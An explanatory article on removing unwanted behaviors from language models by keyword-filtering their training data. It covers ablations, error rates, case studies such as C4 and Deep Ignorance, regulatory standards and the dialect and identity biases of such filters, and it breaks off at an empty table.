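# Removing Learned Behaviors from Language Models by Keyword Filtering of Training Data

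## What keyword filtering is and what "removing a behavior" means

Keyword filtering deletes texts from a language model's training data if they contain any word or string on a developer's blocklist, regardless of what the texts mean. Developers hope that a model trained on the remaining text will lack some unwanted behavior, such as swearing or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. The main alternative is a classifier filter, in which a trained model scores each text and a program deletes those that score above a threshold. Some developers use both, starting with the blocklist, because matching words takes far less compute than scoring billions of documents with a model.

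Keyword filtering happens before training or between training stages, so what it can achieve depends on how a model acquires its behavior.

### How a model acquires its behavior

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text in batches. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts, manners and unwanted behaviors through these small adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand.

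Developers filter by machine because the training data is too large for people to read. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages for its open-weight model Beam, had 97 billion documents left after deleting exact duplicates, and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

Many developers then add a stage called midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on more carefully chosen material. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, usually in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers written by people or other models. Much as in the earlier stages, training makes the tokens of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a set of tasks, a scoring rule called the reward rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds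 of answer more likely. Reflection's main reinforcement learning run produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks.

A keyword filter can only act on stored text. Pretraining, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning all use stored text, but reinforcement learning mostly doesn't, because the model generates most of the text during training. A developer can filter the list of training tasks, or keep the model's answers from becoming fine-tuning examples for a later model, but stopping a reward from favoring a habit requires changing the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that used goblin metaphors increasingly often, which the company addressed by both filtering training data and changing the reward.

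The stages also build on one another. Filtering the fine-tuning examples doesn't remove what the model learned in pretraining, and a later stage can teach a behavior again even if the pretraining data was filtered.

### A comparison of two training runs

Filtering changes the data used in later training and removes nothing from a model that has already been trained. If a developer deletes every page about a subject today, a model that finished training last month retains everything it learned about that subject. The deletion affects only the next model or the next training stage, which will not use those pages.

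So the sentence "the filter removed the behavior" is shorthand for a claim about two training runs. Write D for the full set of training texts, F for the texts that the filter flags, and b(D) for how often a model trained on D shows the behavior. The effect of the filter is then

b(D) − b(D without F)

with everything else about the two runs held equal. The second term alone proves little. A filtered model that never swears may owe its manners to the filter, or to fine-tuning on polite answers, or it may be that a model of that size and purpose would hardly have sworn anyway. An experiment that supplies both terms is a filtering ablation.

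Models trained on filtered and unfiltered text must otherwise be trained alike, because a lower score on biology questions could simply reflect less training or less scientific text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained a baseline model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and compared it with models trained on filtered text. Their stricter filter, a plain blocklist, deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the annealing phase, a shorter closing phase of training. To match the baseline's token count, they trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining text. In a milder version, a classifier re-examined the annealing documents that the blocklist had flagged. The researchers then replaced the deleted documents with flagged ones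 that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

The compute required gives developers of large commercial models a strong reason not to run the comparison at full size. Pretraining Beam occupied 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for nearly four weeks, and training a second copy on unfiltered data would have required the same again. Researchers therefore run most ablations on far smaller models, and the results may not carry over to large ones.

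Two other techniques have similar aims. Machine unlearning changes the parameters of a trained model so that it loses something it has learned. Output blocking puts a second program, often called a guardrail, between the model and the user to catch harmful requests and answers, without changing the model's parameters.

### Four kinds of target

"Behavior" covers very different things, and a word list suits some of them much better than others.

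The simplest behaviors to remove are matters of wording and tone, such as a customer-service chatbot swearing or opening every reply with the same phrase. These behaviors more or less consist of the words used, so a keyword list at least targets the behavior itself.

Specialist knowledge has a recognizable vocabulary, but it is harder to filter by keyword because other kinds of text use the same words. Instructions for servicing a gas boiler mention valves and burners, but so do sales brochures, news reports and school physics texts. Developers who filter out knowledge are usually worried about weapons, especially biological ones, where the overlap with ordinary medicine and research is large.

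A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, as distinct from knowing a fact or using a word. One example is an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The assistant may praise a weak poem and a hopeless business plan in replies that share no distinctive words, so it's not obvious which words to block. Words such as "flattery" mostly occur in texts *about* flattery, including those that warn against it.

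Finally, some traits leave no visible sign in the data. A model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers the other model wrote. The lists don't contain the word "owl" or any other word that a filter could match.

### The assumption behind the list

Every keyword filter depends on the assumption that the texts that teach a behavior share words that other texts lack. This assumption can fail in two independent ways. If some of the texts that teach the behavior don't contain the listed words, the filter leaves them in, and the model may learn the behavior from them. If harmless texts contain the listed words, the filter deletes them too, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from them. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, write that filtering with a widely used list of sexual vocabulary removes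 any text that contains a listed word, "with no attention to context".

Keyword filtering also works only if the model learns the behavior from texts that display or describe it. A model might instead infer a missing fact from related facts left in the training data, or acquire a habit from a reward in post-training. In either case, even a keyword list that caught every relevant text and nothing else would not remove the behavior.

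The assumption holds almost by definition for swearing and is false by construction for the owl-loving model. Knowledge and dispositions fall in between, and only an ablation can show how much of them a keyword list removes.

### Who filters, and how much they tell

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) gives the broadest overview, covering 55 technical reports on English-language models. Stranisci and Hardmeier took most of the reports from public leaderboards, searched them for terms such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and followed up the papers the reports cited. They sorted what they found into eight strategies for keeping harmful content out of pretraining data. Some of these are choices about which data to include rather than filters in the strict sense.

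| Strategy | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as upvoted links on Reddit | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Drop pages that look too unlike a set of good ones | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop texts that a trained model marks as toxic | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo |
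| Rule-based | Drop texts by word lists or other fixed rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blacklists | Drop everything from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Have people help to choose or rate the data | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy, by its own account | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5 |

Keyword filters belong in the rule-based row, which has only the three entries shown. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of any strategy in the reports on ten other models, including Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, but a developer can filter heavily without reporting it.

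They also found that disclosure has declined. In their account, the makers of early models such as BERT gave harmful content little thought. The next generation of developers filtered their data and published the details, as with C4, a collection of web pages released both with and without the filter. Later developers mostly describe their filtering in a sentence or two, without releasing the code or results, and have shifted their efforts to reduce harm to post-training. This explanation is a little oversimplified, since it credits a critical paper from 2021 with starting the open phase, while C4 dates from 2020. But the trend towards vaguer reports is easy to confirm from newer ones.

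Where the large developers name a method for filtering training data, they name classifiers. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, reports that the pretraining data was filtered for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, with filters built for the earlier GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Neither account explains how the filters select text. For GPT-5, OpenAI names its Moderation API, a content-scoring service, and "safety classifiers". Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among several cleaning methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes most of its data pipeline in great detail but the removal of harmful content only in general terms. None of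 these descriptions mentions a word list, though "filtering" could include one.

Word lists are easier to find in smaller and more open projects. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes ELMOD, a German and English model small enough for a phone, which the Fraunhofer research organization trained on a tight budget. The team used the German and English versions of a public list of obscene words that was also used for C4. C4's rule discards a whole page if it contains a listed word, while ELMOD's discards a text only if more than 0.5% of its words are profane, so a long article with a single profane word is kept. The team used rules and lists early because they take much less compute than trained models and reduce the work left for later steps. The milder version of the *Deep Ignorance* pipeline also starts with a list, using a blocklist to find candidates and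 a classifier to decide on them.

### What regulators ask for

China comes closest to making keyword filtering official. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025, requires providers to filter all training data before use to remove "illegal and unhealthy information". It lists keywords, classification models and manual spot checks as methods and allows others, so strictly read, it requires filtering but not the use of keywords.

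An appendix of reference methods describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, that covers 17 categories of risk. Eight categories concern political and public-order content, from incitement to subvert state power to pornography, and need at least 200 keywords each. The other nine concern discrimination and need at least 100 each. An assessor then tests at least a tenth of the data with keywords, classifiers or similar tools and expects 98% of it to pass. If the developer filtered with the same keywords, a pass shows little more than that the filter ran. The manual check, in which people read at least 4,000 items and 96% must be clean, is more informative.

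Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), in a guide to the Chinese rules, lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory, and the standard's American translators say it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are. A companion standard deals specifically with training data. Its public draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), calls for methods such as keyword searches on both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and it places the keyword library in an appendix that forms part of the requirements. The final version dates from April 2025, but the translators had found no public copy by November 2025.

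The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks them to describe how they detect and remove illegal content, but the EU does not prescribe a method, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project has since found 80 such summaries and criticizes them as vague and incomplete. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, covers illegal content in one sentence, which lists the measures as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

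## How a keyword list selects text, and how to count its errors

Besides the word list, the developer of a keyword filter chooses how to compare the words with the text, how many matches a document may contain, how much text to delete around a match, and what to replace that text with. Two filters with the same list can therefore delete very different text.

### Precision, recall and collateral loss

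As before, let D be the full set of training documents and F the ones that the filter flags. Let T be the documents that really belong to the target, as a careful reader would judge them. Three ratios describe the filter's errors:

precision = (documents in both F and T) / (documents in F)

recall = (documents in both F and T) / (documents in T)

collateral loss = (documents in F but not in T) / (documents in D but not in T)

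Precision is the share of removed documents that should have been removed, and recall is the share of target documents that the filter removes. Collateral loss can be measured as the share of legitimate documents that the filter removes, also called the false positive rate. All three can also be measured in tokens instead of documents, and the results can differ a lot.

Neither recall nor collateral loss means much alone, because a filter can get perfect recall by deleting everything and zero collateral loss by deleting nothing. None of the three metrics measures how filtering changes the trained model. Measuring that requires an ablation.

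### Building the list

The simplest way to make a keyword list is to write it by hand. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to remove discussion of AI systems, especially misbehaving ones, from a training set. Their final list had 685 entries, such as "superintelligence", in nine categories. To check the list, they labeled 529 documents, of which 230 portrayed misaligned AI or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They wanted the list to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the training data.

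Borrowing a list is quicker than writing one, but the borrowed list was made for another purpose. Google researchers built the web collection C4 to train their model T5, and filtered it with a word list from the stock-photo company Shutterstock. According to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), Shutterstock used the list to filter suggestions from its autocomplete and recommendation systems. The compilers chose terms for things they wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, and they admit that this judgment is subjective and varies between cultures.

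This test is sensible for autocomplete, where a false positive does almost no harm because the user can type the missing word. When a training data filter matches the same word, it deletes the whole web page, so the model can't learn from anything else on it.

*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes a more selective use of existing keyword lists for ROOTS, a multilingual training collection. Native speakers pruned the lists, with instructions to keep only words associated with pornography and systematically used in a sexual context, and to remove all insults and all words referring to race or sexual orientation. This lowers recall somewhat, since a page full of racial abuse may now pass, but it keeps a great deal of ordinary writing about race and sexuality in the training data.

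A developer who has sample documents can also have a language model extract the list from them. *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment on filtering out hazardous biology, started with 15,231 scientific papers from an expert-selected set on the target subject. Llama 3.3 70B picked out specialized terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then judged in a second pass whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers then compared the target papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list had 6,178 terms.

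That 40% threshold is fairly permissive, since a term can qualify even when most of its occurrences are in harmless papers. *Deep Ignorance* prints a random sample of its list, which includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Terms extracted from journal articles may also miss a lecture or a forum post that covers the same material in plainer words.

Adding a term to the keyword list can raise recall and collateral loss but never lower either. Useful terms catch many additional targets for each additional legitimate document they remove.

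### Matching words to text

A filter usually normalizes text before comparing it with the keyword list, erasing differences that shouldn't matter. The most common step is to convert everything to lower case, so that "Word" and "WORD" both match "word". This raises recall but somewhat lowers precision where capitals carry meaning. Tice and colleagues ignore case, so the keyword MIRI on their list, the initials of an AI safety organization, also matches the name of Miri, a city in Malaysia.

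The developer then chooses between substring matching, which finds the listed letters anywhere, even inside a longer word, and whole-word matching, which finds the word only where it stands alone. "Sex" is on the C4 list, so substring matching would delete every page that mentions Essex. C4 avoids this by matching whole words. In a copy of its code that the model-hosting company Hugging Face once distributed, the pattern requires a character other than the letters a to z on each side of the listed word. A hyphen meets that requirement, so the pattern still matches "same-sex marriage".

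Whole-word matching lowers recall because it misses plurals and other inflected forms that aren't on the list. The C4 pattern also misses a listed word at the start of a line, where no character precedes it. These gaps may partly explain why the filtered C4 contains "swastika" over 72,000 times even though the word is on the list, a finding that Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* attributes to the *Washington Post*.

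A keyword filter's errors also depend on which text it searches. C4's code first applies other cleaning rules, such as dropping lines that lack closing punctuation or have fewer than three words, and looks for listed words only in what remains. An obscene word in a menu or headline therefore often doesn't cause the page to be removed. Other filters search the web address instead of the text. In the pipeline that *FLUX* (2026) describes, two rules that look for strings in addresses removed only 739 documents in total, while the final collection kept 37.9 million. Address rules can't delete a page because of a stray word in its text, but they depend on the site having a revealing name.

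### The trigger and the length of the document

The trigger is the rule that determines which keyword matches are enough to select a text. The strictest trigger is the any-hit rule, which selects a text if it contains a single match. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) used this rule to build C4 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*.

The trouble with this rule is that long documents contain more words and so have more chances of an accidental match. Suppose that each word of a legitimate text has the same small probability q of matching the list by accident, independently of the other words. For a text of n words,

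P(at least one match) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

P(at least two matches) = 1 − (1 − q)^n − nq(1 − q)^(n−1)

With one accidental match per 20,000 words (q = 0.00005), a 500-word text has a 2.5% chance of a match and a 5,000-word text has a 22% chance. Requiring two matches cuts the chance for the 5,000-word text to about 2.6%. The last column of the table uses the limit of 0.5% profane words from the German-English model ELMOD.

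| Length of legitimate text | Deleted by any hit | Deleted by two hits | Deleted above 0.5% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 2.5% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| 5,000 words | 22% | 2.6% | under 0.001% |
| 50,000 words | 92% | 71% | under 0.001% |

So a two-hit rule helps with articles but does little for books. Longer lists cause more accidental matches, because q is roughly the sum of the accidental match rates of all the terms. Doubling the list with equally common words has the same effect as doubling the length of every document.

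The independence assumption is false for real text because words cluster. A medical article that uses a listed anatomical term once will probably use it ten more times. For a given average rate of accidental matches, clustering puts them in fewer documents, so the any-hit rule deletes fewer legitimate texts than the formula predicts. But the legitimate texts that do match tend to match several times, so requiring two matches before deletion spares fewer of them than it would if matches were independent. Counting only *different* listed words would help with the medical article, but not with one that uses several related terms from the list.

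Requiring words to co-occur is another way to demand more evidence before removing a document. Tice and colleagues use some terms, such as the names of AI companies, that are each enough to remove a document. A general word such as "robot" counts only if the document also contains a word from another group, such as "kills" or "dangerous". This rule keeps a short description of a robot vacuum cleaner, but a long document can contain both words many pages apart in unrelated passages, so long documents are again more likely to match by chance.

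Density rules correct for text length but lower recall. A 5,000-word article with ten obscene words in one vicious paragraph has a density of 0.2%, below ELMOD's 0.5% threshold, so the rule keeps it. In texts under 200 words, a single profane word exceeds the threshold, so the rule works exactly like the any-hit rule. ROOTS also uses a density rule, which together with its pruned lists removed about 1% of the documents in each language.

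The developer can adjust the threshold. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes an adjustable threshold for a different task, cleaning up text in less common languages. Its filter deletes a sentence if too *few* of its words appear on a list of known words in the language. Raising the required share yields cleaner text but discards more genuine sentences, so the developer can set it according to how much noise is acceptable in the later use.

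### The length effect in C4

C4 shows what an any-hit rule does to a real collection. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published versions of C4 with and without the word filter that otherwise use the same cleaning rules.

| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word filter | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the word filter | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
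| Difference | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The filter removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the deleted documents were on average over three times as long as the ones it kept. Counting only documents would badly underestimate how much text the filter removed.

The subtraction is slightly imprecise because C4's code removes duplicate lines after it applies the word list, so deduplication compares different sets of pages in the two versions. Hugging Face's count for the version without the filter is also a little lower, at 393.8 million. Neither point changes the overall result.

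Accidental matches could account for most of this gap. If a page's chance of a match were proportional to its length, the deleted pages would be 1 + v² times as long as the average page, where v is the standard deviation of page length divided by the mean. The deleted pages had 2.8 times as many tokens as the average page before filtering, which would require v to be about 1.3. That is not an unusual spread for web pages. But correct matches could also produce the gap, because erotic stories, which the filter was meant to flag, are long and full of listed words. The totals can't separate the two explanations, so someone has to check what the deleted pages were about.

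### What the filter deletes and what replaces it

A keyword filter usually deletes the whole document when it finds a match. C4's filters delete the whole page for an obscene word but only the line for the word "Javascript". Raffel and colleagues added the Javascript rule because many pages carried a warning to switch Javascript on. The rule also deletes a line in which someone mentions learning Javascript in 2009, but it keeps the rest of the page.

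Filtering smaller units removes less harmless text, since one accidental match deletes a sentence instead of a 5,000-word article. It also leaves more of the unwanted material in the data. If a page explains something unwanted over twenty sentences and uses listed words in four of them, a sentence filter leaves sixteen for the model to learn from. The smallest unit is the token, which training can skip while still using the surrounding text.

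Filtering larger units of text can remove many pages that contain no listed expression. The filter in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocks whole websites. One criterion is whether the share of a site's pages containing listed expressions exceeds 0.005, which apparently means half a percent. If so, a site with 1,000 pages loses all of them when six contain a listed expression. The developers set the thresholds by hand and prioritized recall over precision to reduce harmful behavior in the trained models. They acknowledge that their blocklist includes many harmless sites as a result.

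After filtering, the developer can accept a smaller training set or replace the deleted text. Tice and colleagues replaced it with random documents that had passed the filter, so their filtered pretraining set had 500 billion tokens, like the unfiltered one, but only 453.5 billion were unique. Replacement doesn't affect precision or recall, but it does affect what the model loses. If a filter mostly deletes medical writing and the developer replaces it with average web pages, the model trains on less medicine and more of everything else. The milder *Deep Ignorance* pipeline limits this shift by using flagged documents that its classifier has cleared as replacements.

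### A worked case, with and without a second stage

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 documents, or 10,000, are targets, and a blocklist has 95% recall and wrongly flags 8% of the legitimate documents. The list catches 9,500 targets, but it also flags 79,200 of the 990,000 legitimate documents. Only 10.7% of the 88,700 flagged documents are targets.

The cause is the rarity of the target. If p is the share of targets in the collection, r the recall and c the collateral loss, then

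precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)c)

The same list would have a precision of 57% if targets made up 10% of the collection, and just over 1% if they made up 0.1%. Because precision depends on the collection, a developer who reports it for a word list also needs to name the collection.

A second stage can fix much of this. For example, a classifier might re-examine the flagged documents and confirm 95% of the targets among them and 5% of the non-targets.

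| | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 88,700 | 12,985 |
| Targets removed | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Legitimate documents removed | 79,200 | 3,960 |
| Targets left in the data | 500 | 975 |
| Precision | 10.7% | 69.5% |
| Recall | 95% | 90.3% |
| Collateral loss | 8% | 0.4% |

Collateral loss falls to a twentieth of what it was, but the number of target pages left in the data nearly doubles. An extra 475 pages per million hardly matter when the target is swearing, but they might when it is dangerous knowledge, and a developer may then prefer to delete everything the list flags.

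The classifier can only clear documents that the list flagged, so it can't recover a target that the list missed. Total recall is the product of the two stages' recalls (0.95 × 0.95 here), so it can't exceed the recall of the list. Developers of two-stage filters therefore make the list broad and accept its poor precision. Even so, the list reduces the number of documents the classifier has to process from a million to 88,700.

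The 5% error rate in this example applies to documents that the list has already flagged, which makes it harder to achieve than it may seem. A classifier that easily tells a virology paper from a recipe may struggle to tell one from a vaccine leaflet, and the list mostly flags documents like the leaflet. *Deep Ignorance* prepared its classifier for this by including about 75,000 flagged web documents, labeled by a larger model, in its training and test data.

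Adjusting the classifier's threshold also changes how many documents are removed. In the final phase of the *Deep Ignorance* training, adding a classifier with a very low threshold, which rejected documents on slight evidence, cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. With a threshold of 0.5, the share was 2.02%.

### Estimating the errors in practice

In the worked case, the number of targets is known in advance, but a real developer has to estimate it. One kind of error is also harder to find than the other. To estimate precision, the developer can read a random sample of a few hundred deleted documents.

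Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed targets are scattered among the documents that the filter kept. In the example, the blocklist leaves 500 targets among 911,300 kept documents, so someone reading these at random would find, on average, one target in about every 1,800.

Researchers therefore test their lists on small labeled collections with many targets in them. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision on one such collection, and 98% recall and 44% precision on a second, which added web documents labeled by a model. More than a third of the documents in the second collection were targets, far more than anyone would expect on the web, which raises the measured precision. But many of the harmless documents were biology papers, which are unusually easy to mistake for targets, and this lowers it. The researchers did not measure either rate on the actual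 training data because labeling enough of it would have been too much work, but they think it is clear that their filters probably delete many harmless documents.

Tice and colleagues reached their goal of 100% recall on the 230 labeled targets, but they had designed the list to catch those documents. Even if the list had missed none of 230 fresh, randomly sampled targets, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The labeled targets also came largely from web pages with science-fiction terms and from collections of writing about AI safety, so they provide little evidence about how many targets the list misses in other sources.

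## Which dialects, identities and topics the lists delete

Dodge and colleagues counted the pages that C4's word list had deleted and examined what those pages were about, which groups of people they mentioned, and which variety of English they were written in.

### Topics

The researchers took a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages and identified the words that were frequent on each page but rare elsewhere. A clustering program used these words to sort the pages into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics.

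The 31% figure is not the list's precision, because the developers of C4 wanted to remove offensive language in general, and a hateful page in a political group is a correct match. The figure also counts pages, so sexual pages would make up more of the deleted text if they were longer than the rest. But hatred and obscenity are unlikely to explain why the list deleted whole groups of medical and scientific pages. Those pages probably contain listed words because their subject requires them.

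A word list that removes an abusive rant because of a word in it also removes any court report that uses the same word. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples from a collection of news text, all containing words from commonly used blocklists. One concerns whether gays and lesbians lack political power, another mentions the use of violence to force a political ultimatum, and a third is an abusive rant telling gay people to keep out of sight.

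### Sexual orientation

Dodge and colleagues next searched for 22 patterns of words about gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion. For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between mention and deletion:

PMI = log [P(mentioned and deleted) / (P(mentioned) × P(deleted))]

The PMI is zero if the list deletes pages containing the term at the average rate, and positive if it deletes them more often. Words for sexual orientation (lesbian, gay, heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual) had the highest PMI, above the racial and ethnic terms.

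The researchers then read a random sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. C4's pattern matches "same-sex", so the filter can delete even a page about marriage law.

The sample is small. Even if the researchers read 50 pages for each word, the true share of pages that were neither offensive nor sexual could be from about 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". The check also gives the list some support, since the researchers judged 78% of the "lesbian" pages and 64% of the "gay" pages to be offensive or sexual. Pornographic sites use words for sexual orientation as labels, which may largely explain why these words have such high PMI values.

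A subject can therefore have a high deletion rate without a high error rate. Comparing errors requires the collateral loss for each subject, such as the share of *harmless* pages about gay people that the list deleted. The researchers can't calculate this from the hand check, because they read only deleted pages.

### Dialect

The audit's best-known result concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Dodge and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on every web page and assigned the page to the dialect with the highest score. They did not try to identify writers by race because they considered that infeasible and ethically questionable.

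The word list deleted 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English and 7.2% of those classed as "other". After filtering, 97.8% of C4's pages were classed as White-aligned English, 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

The researchers did not adjust these rates for the subject or length of the pages, so the rates don't show that dialect itself makes the list more likely to delete a page. Song lyrics, for instance, may contain more profanity than product descriptions in any dialect.

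Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, reapplied the same classifier and list to C4. They counted 447,032 pages in the African American class without the word filter and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. This is a little below the original figure but still several times the rate for White-aligned pages. The dialect was already very rare in C4, and the filter reduced its share from about 0.11% of pages to about 0.08%.

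### Testing the dialect labels

All of these rates depend on the classifier, which Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They had no large set of texts by known speakers of the dialect, so they used location as a substitute. They collected about 59 million tweets with known locations in the United States and matched each to census figures on the racial and ethnic makeup of the surrounding area. A statistical model then learned which words were typical of which population. Given a new text, it estimates how much of the language belongs to each of four categories.

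The label describes language, not people. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* notes that many African Americans don't speak the dialect and some of its speakers aren't African American. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), which uses the same labels, therefore calls the tweets "black-aligned" and "white-aligned".

Another problem is that the classifier was built for tweets, while C4 consists of web pages. To test the classifier on C4, Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of African American English with a background in linguistics. The annotators judged 1,054 texts that the classifier had assigned to the dialect with a score of at least 0.5.

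| Classifier's score for the dialect | Texts in C4 | Share in which annotators found dialect features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Most of the texts did not contain the dialect, and the classifier was least accurate where its scores were highest. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms and the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These lists probably scored high because they were full of words common in tweets from African American neighborhoods and had few ordinary sentences to lower the average. The annotators also found other varieties of English, including a religious text in Hawaiian Creole.

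This weakens the claim that C4's list deleted 42% of the African American English on the web pages, but it doesn't follow that the true rate is lower. Let R be the deletion rate for all pages with the label, a the share of deleted pages that really contain the dialect, and b the same share among the kept pages. The deletion rate for pages that have the label and really contain the dialect is then

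aR / (aR + b(1 − R))

This is higher than R whenever a is greater than b. For example, if half of the deleted pages and 40% of the kept ones were really in the dialect, an overall deletion rate of 42% would mean that about 48% of the pages really in the dialect were deleted.

Deas and colleagues found that their annotators recognized the dialect more often in deleted texts than in kept ones. They also ran a second classifier that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as the omission of "is" in "he at home". All 17 were less frequent after filtering. So the mislabeled pages probably make the list's effect on the dialect look smaller than it is.

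This argument has two gaps. First, a page is put in the African American class if that score is the highest of its four, even if it is below 0.5. At least three quarters of the pages labeled this way scored below 0.5, and the annotators read none of them. Second, no one knows how many pages in the dialect were put in the White-aligned class, or how many of those the list deleted. The audits support the conclusion that the list deletes African American English disproportionately, but they do not establish a precise rate.

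### What the list leaves behind

Of the texts with dialect features that survived the word filter, Deas and colleagues' annotators thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Most of that 51% did not seem to come from a human writer. Others were forum posts with exaggerated slang or corporate social media posts, including one that told readers to "ball out by clicking the link below".

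Nearly 15% of the pages labeled as African American English shared a run of eight tokens with a known hip hop lyric, and the word filter reduced this to 12%. Lyrics are a real use of the dialect, but they don't represent how its speakers talk in daily life or how they would write to a chatbot.

The filter did remove some of what its developers wanted to remove. Annotators judged whether it would ever be appropriate for a language model to write each text, and whether the text reinforced stereotypes. Inappropriate and stereotyping texts were both less common after filtering, but the annotators still found 28.9% of the surviving dialect texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many of these contained listed words that the writers had respelled or partly replaced with asterisks.

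These two percentages are not very reliable because the annotators often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more on whether a text contained dialect features, with a kappa of 0.75.

### Classifier filters and the same dialect

Replacing the word list with a trained model doesn't necessarily help. Deas and colleagues tested 16 model-based filters, which developers use to detect English, toxicity or high quality, on pages from the web collection RedPajama-v2. They compared pages labeled as African American English with an equal number labeled as White-aligned. For 13 of the 16 filters, the average score of the African American English pages made deletion more likely. Two of the three exceptions were trained on examples of good text that came partly from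 Wikipedia.

This experiment used the same dialect classifier and included only pages that scored at least 0.8. In C4, fewer than a third of the texts in that range contained dialect features. Some of the 13 filters may therefore have been giving low scores to lists of search terms and rappers' names, as a quality filter should. The researchers compared average scores rather than the pages a developer would delete at a given threshold, so the result shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

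A second experiment used texts of known origin, namely transcribed conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the conversations over the other two sources. Knowing the origin avoids the labeling problem, but the experiment included no conversations in mainstream English for comparison. Transcripts of natural speech are also scarce on the web, so a filter that favors them has few to keep.

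### Gender and origin

Deleting a text also removes whatever it mentions from the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured this for named people in five samples of web pages, each with about 103,000 documents. They used a program to find personal names and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. On average, a sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and two thirds of those mentions were of Western men. Their "post-colonial" group covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

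They then applied seven filters and counted how many mentions each one removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
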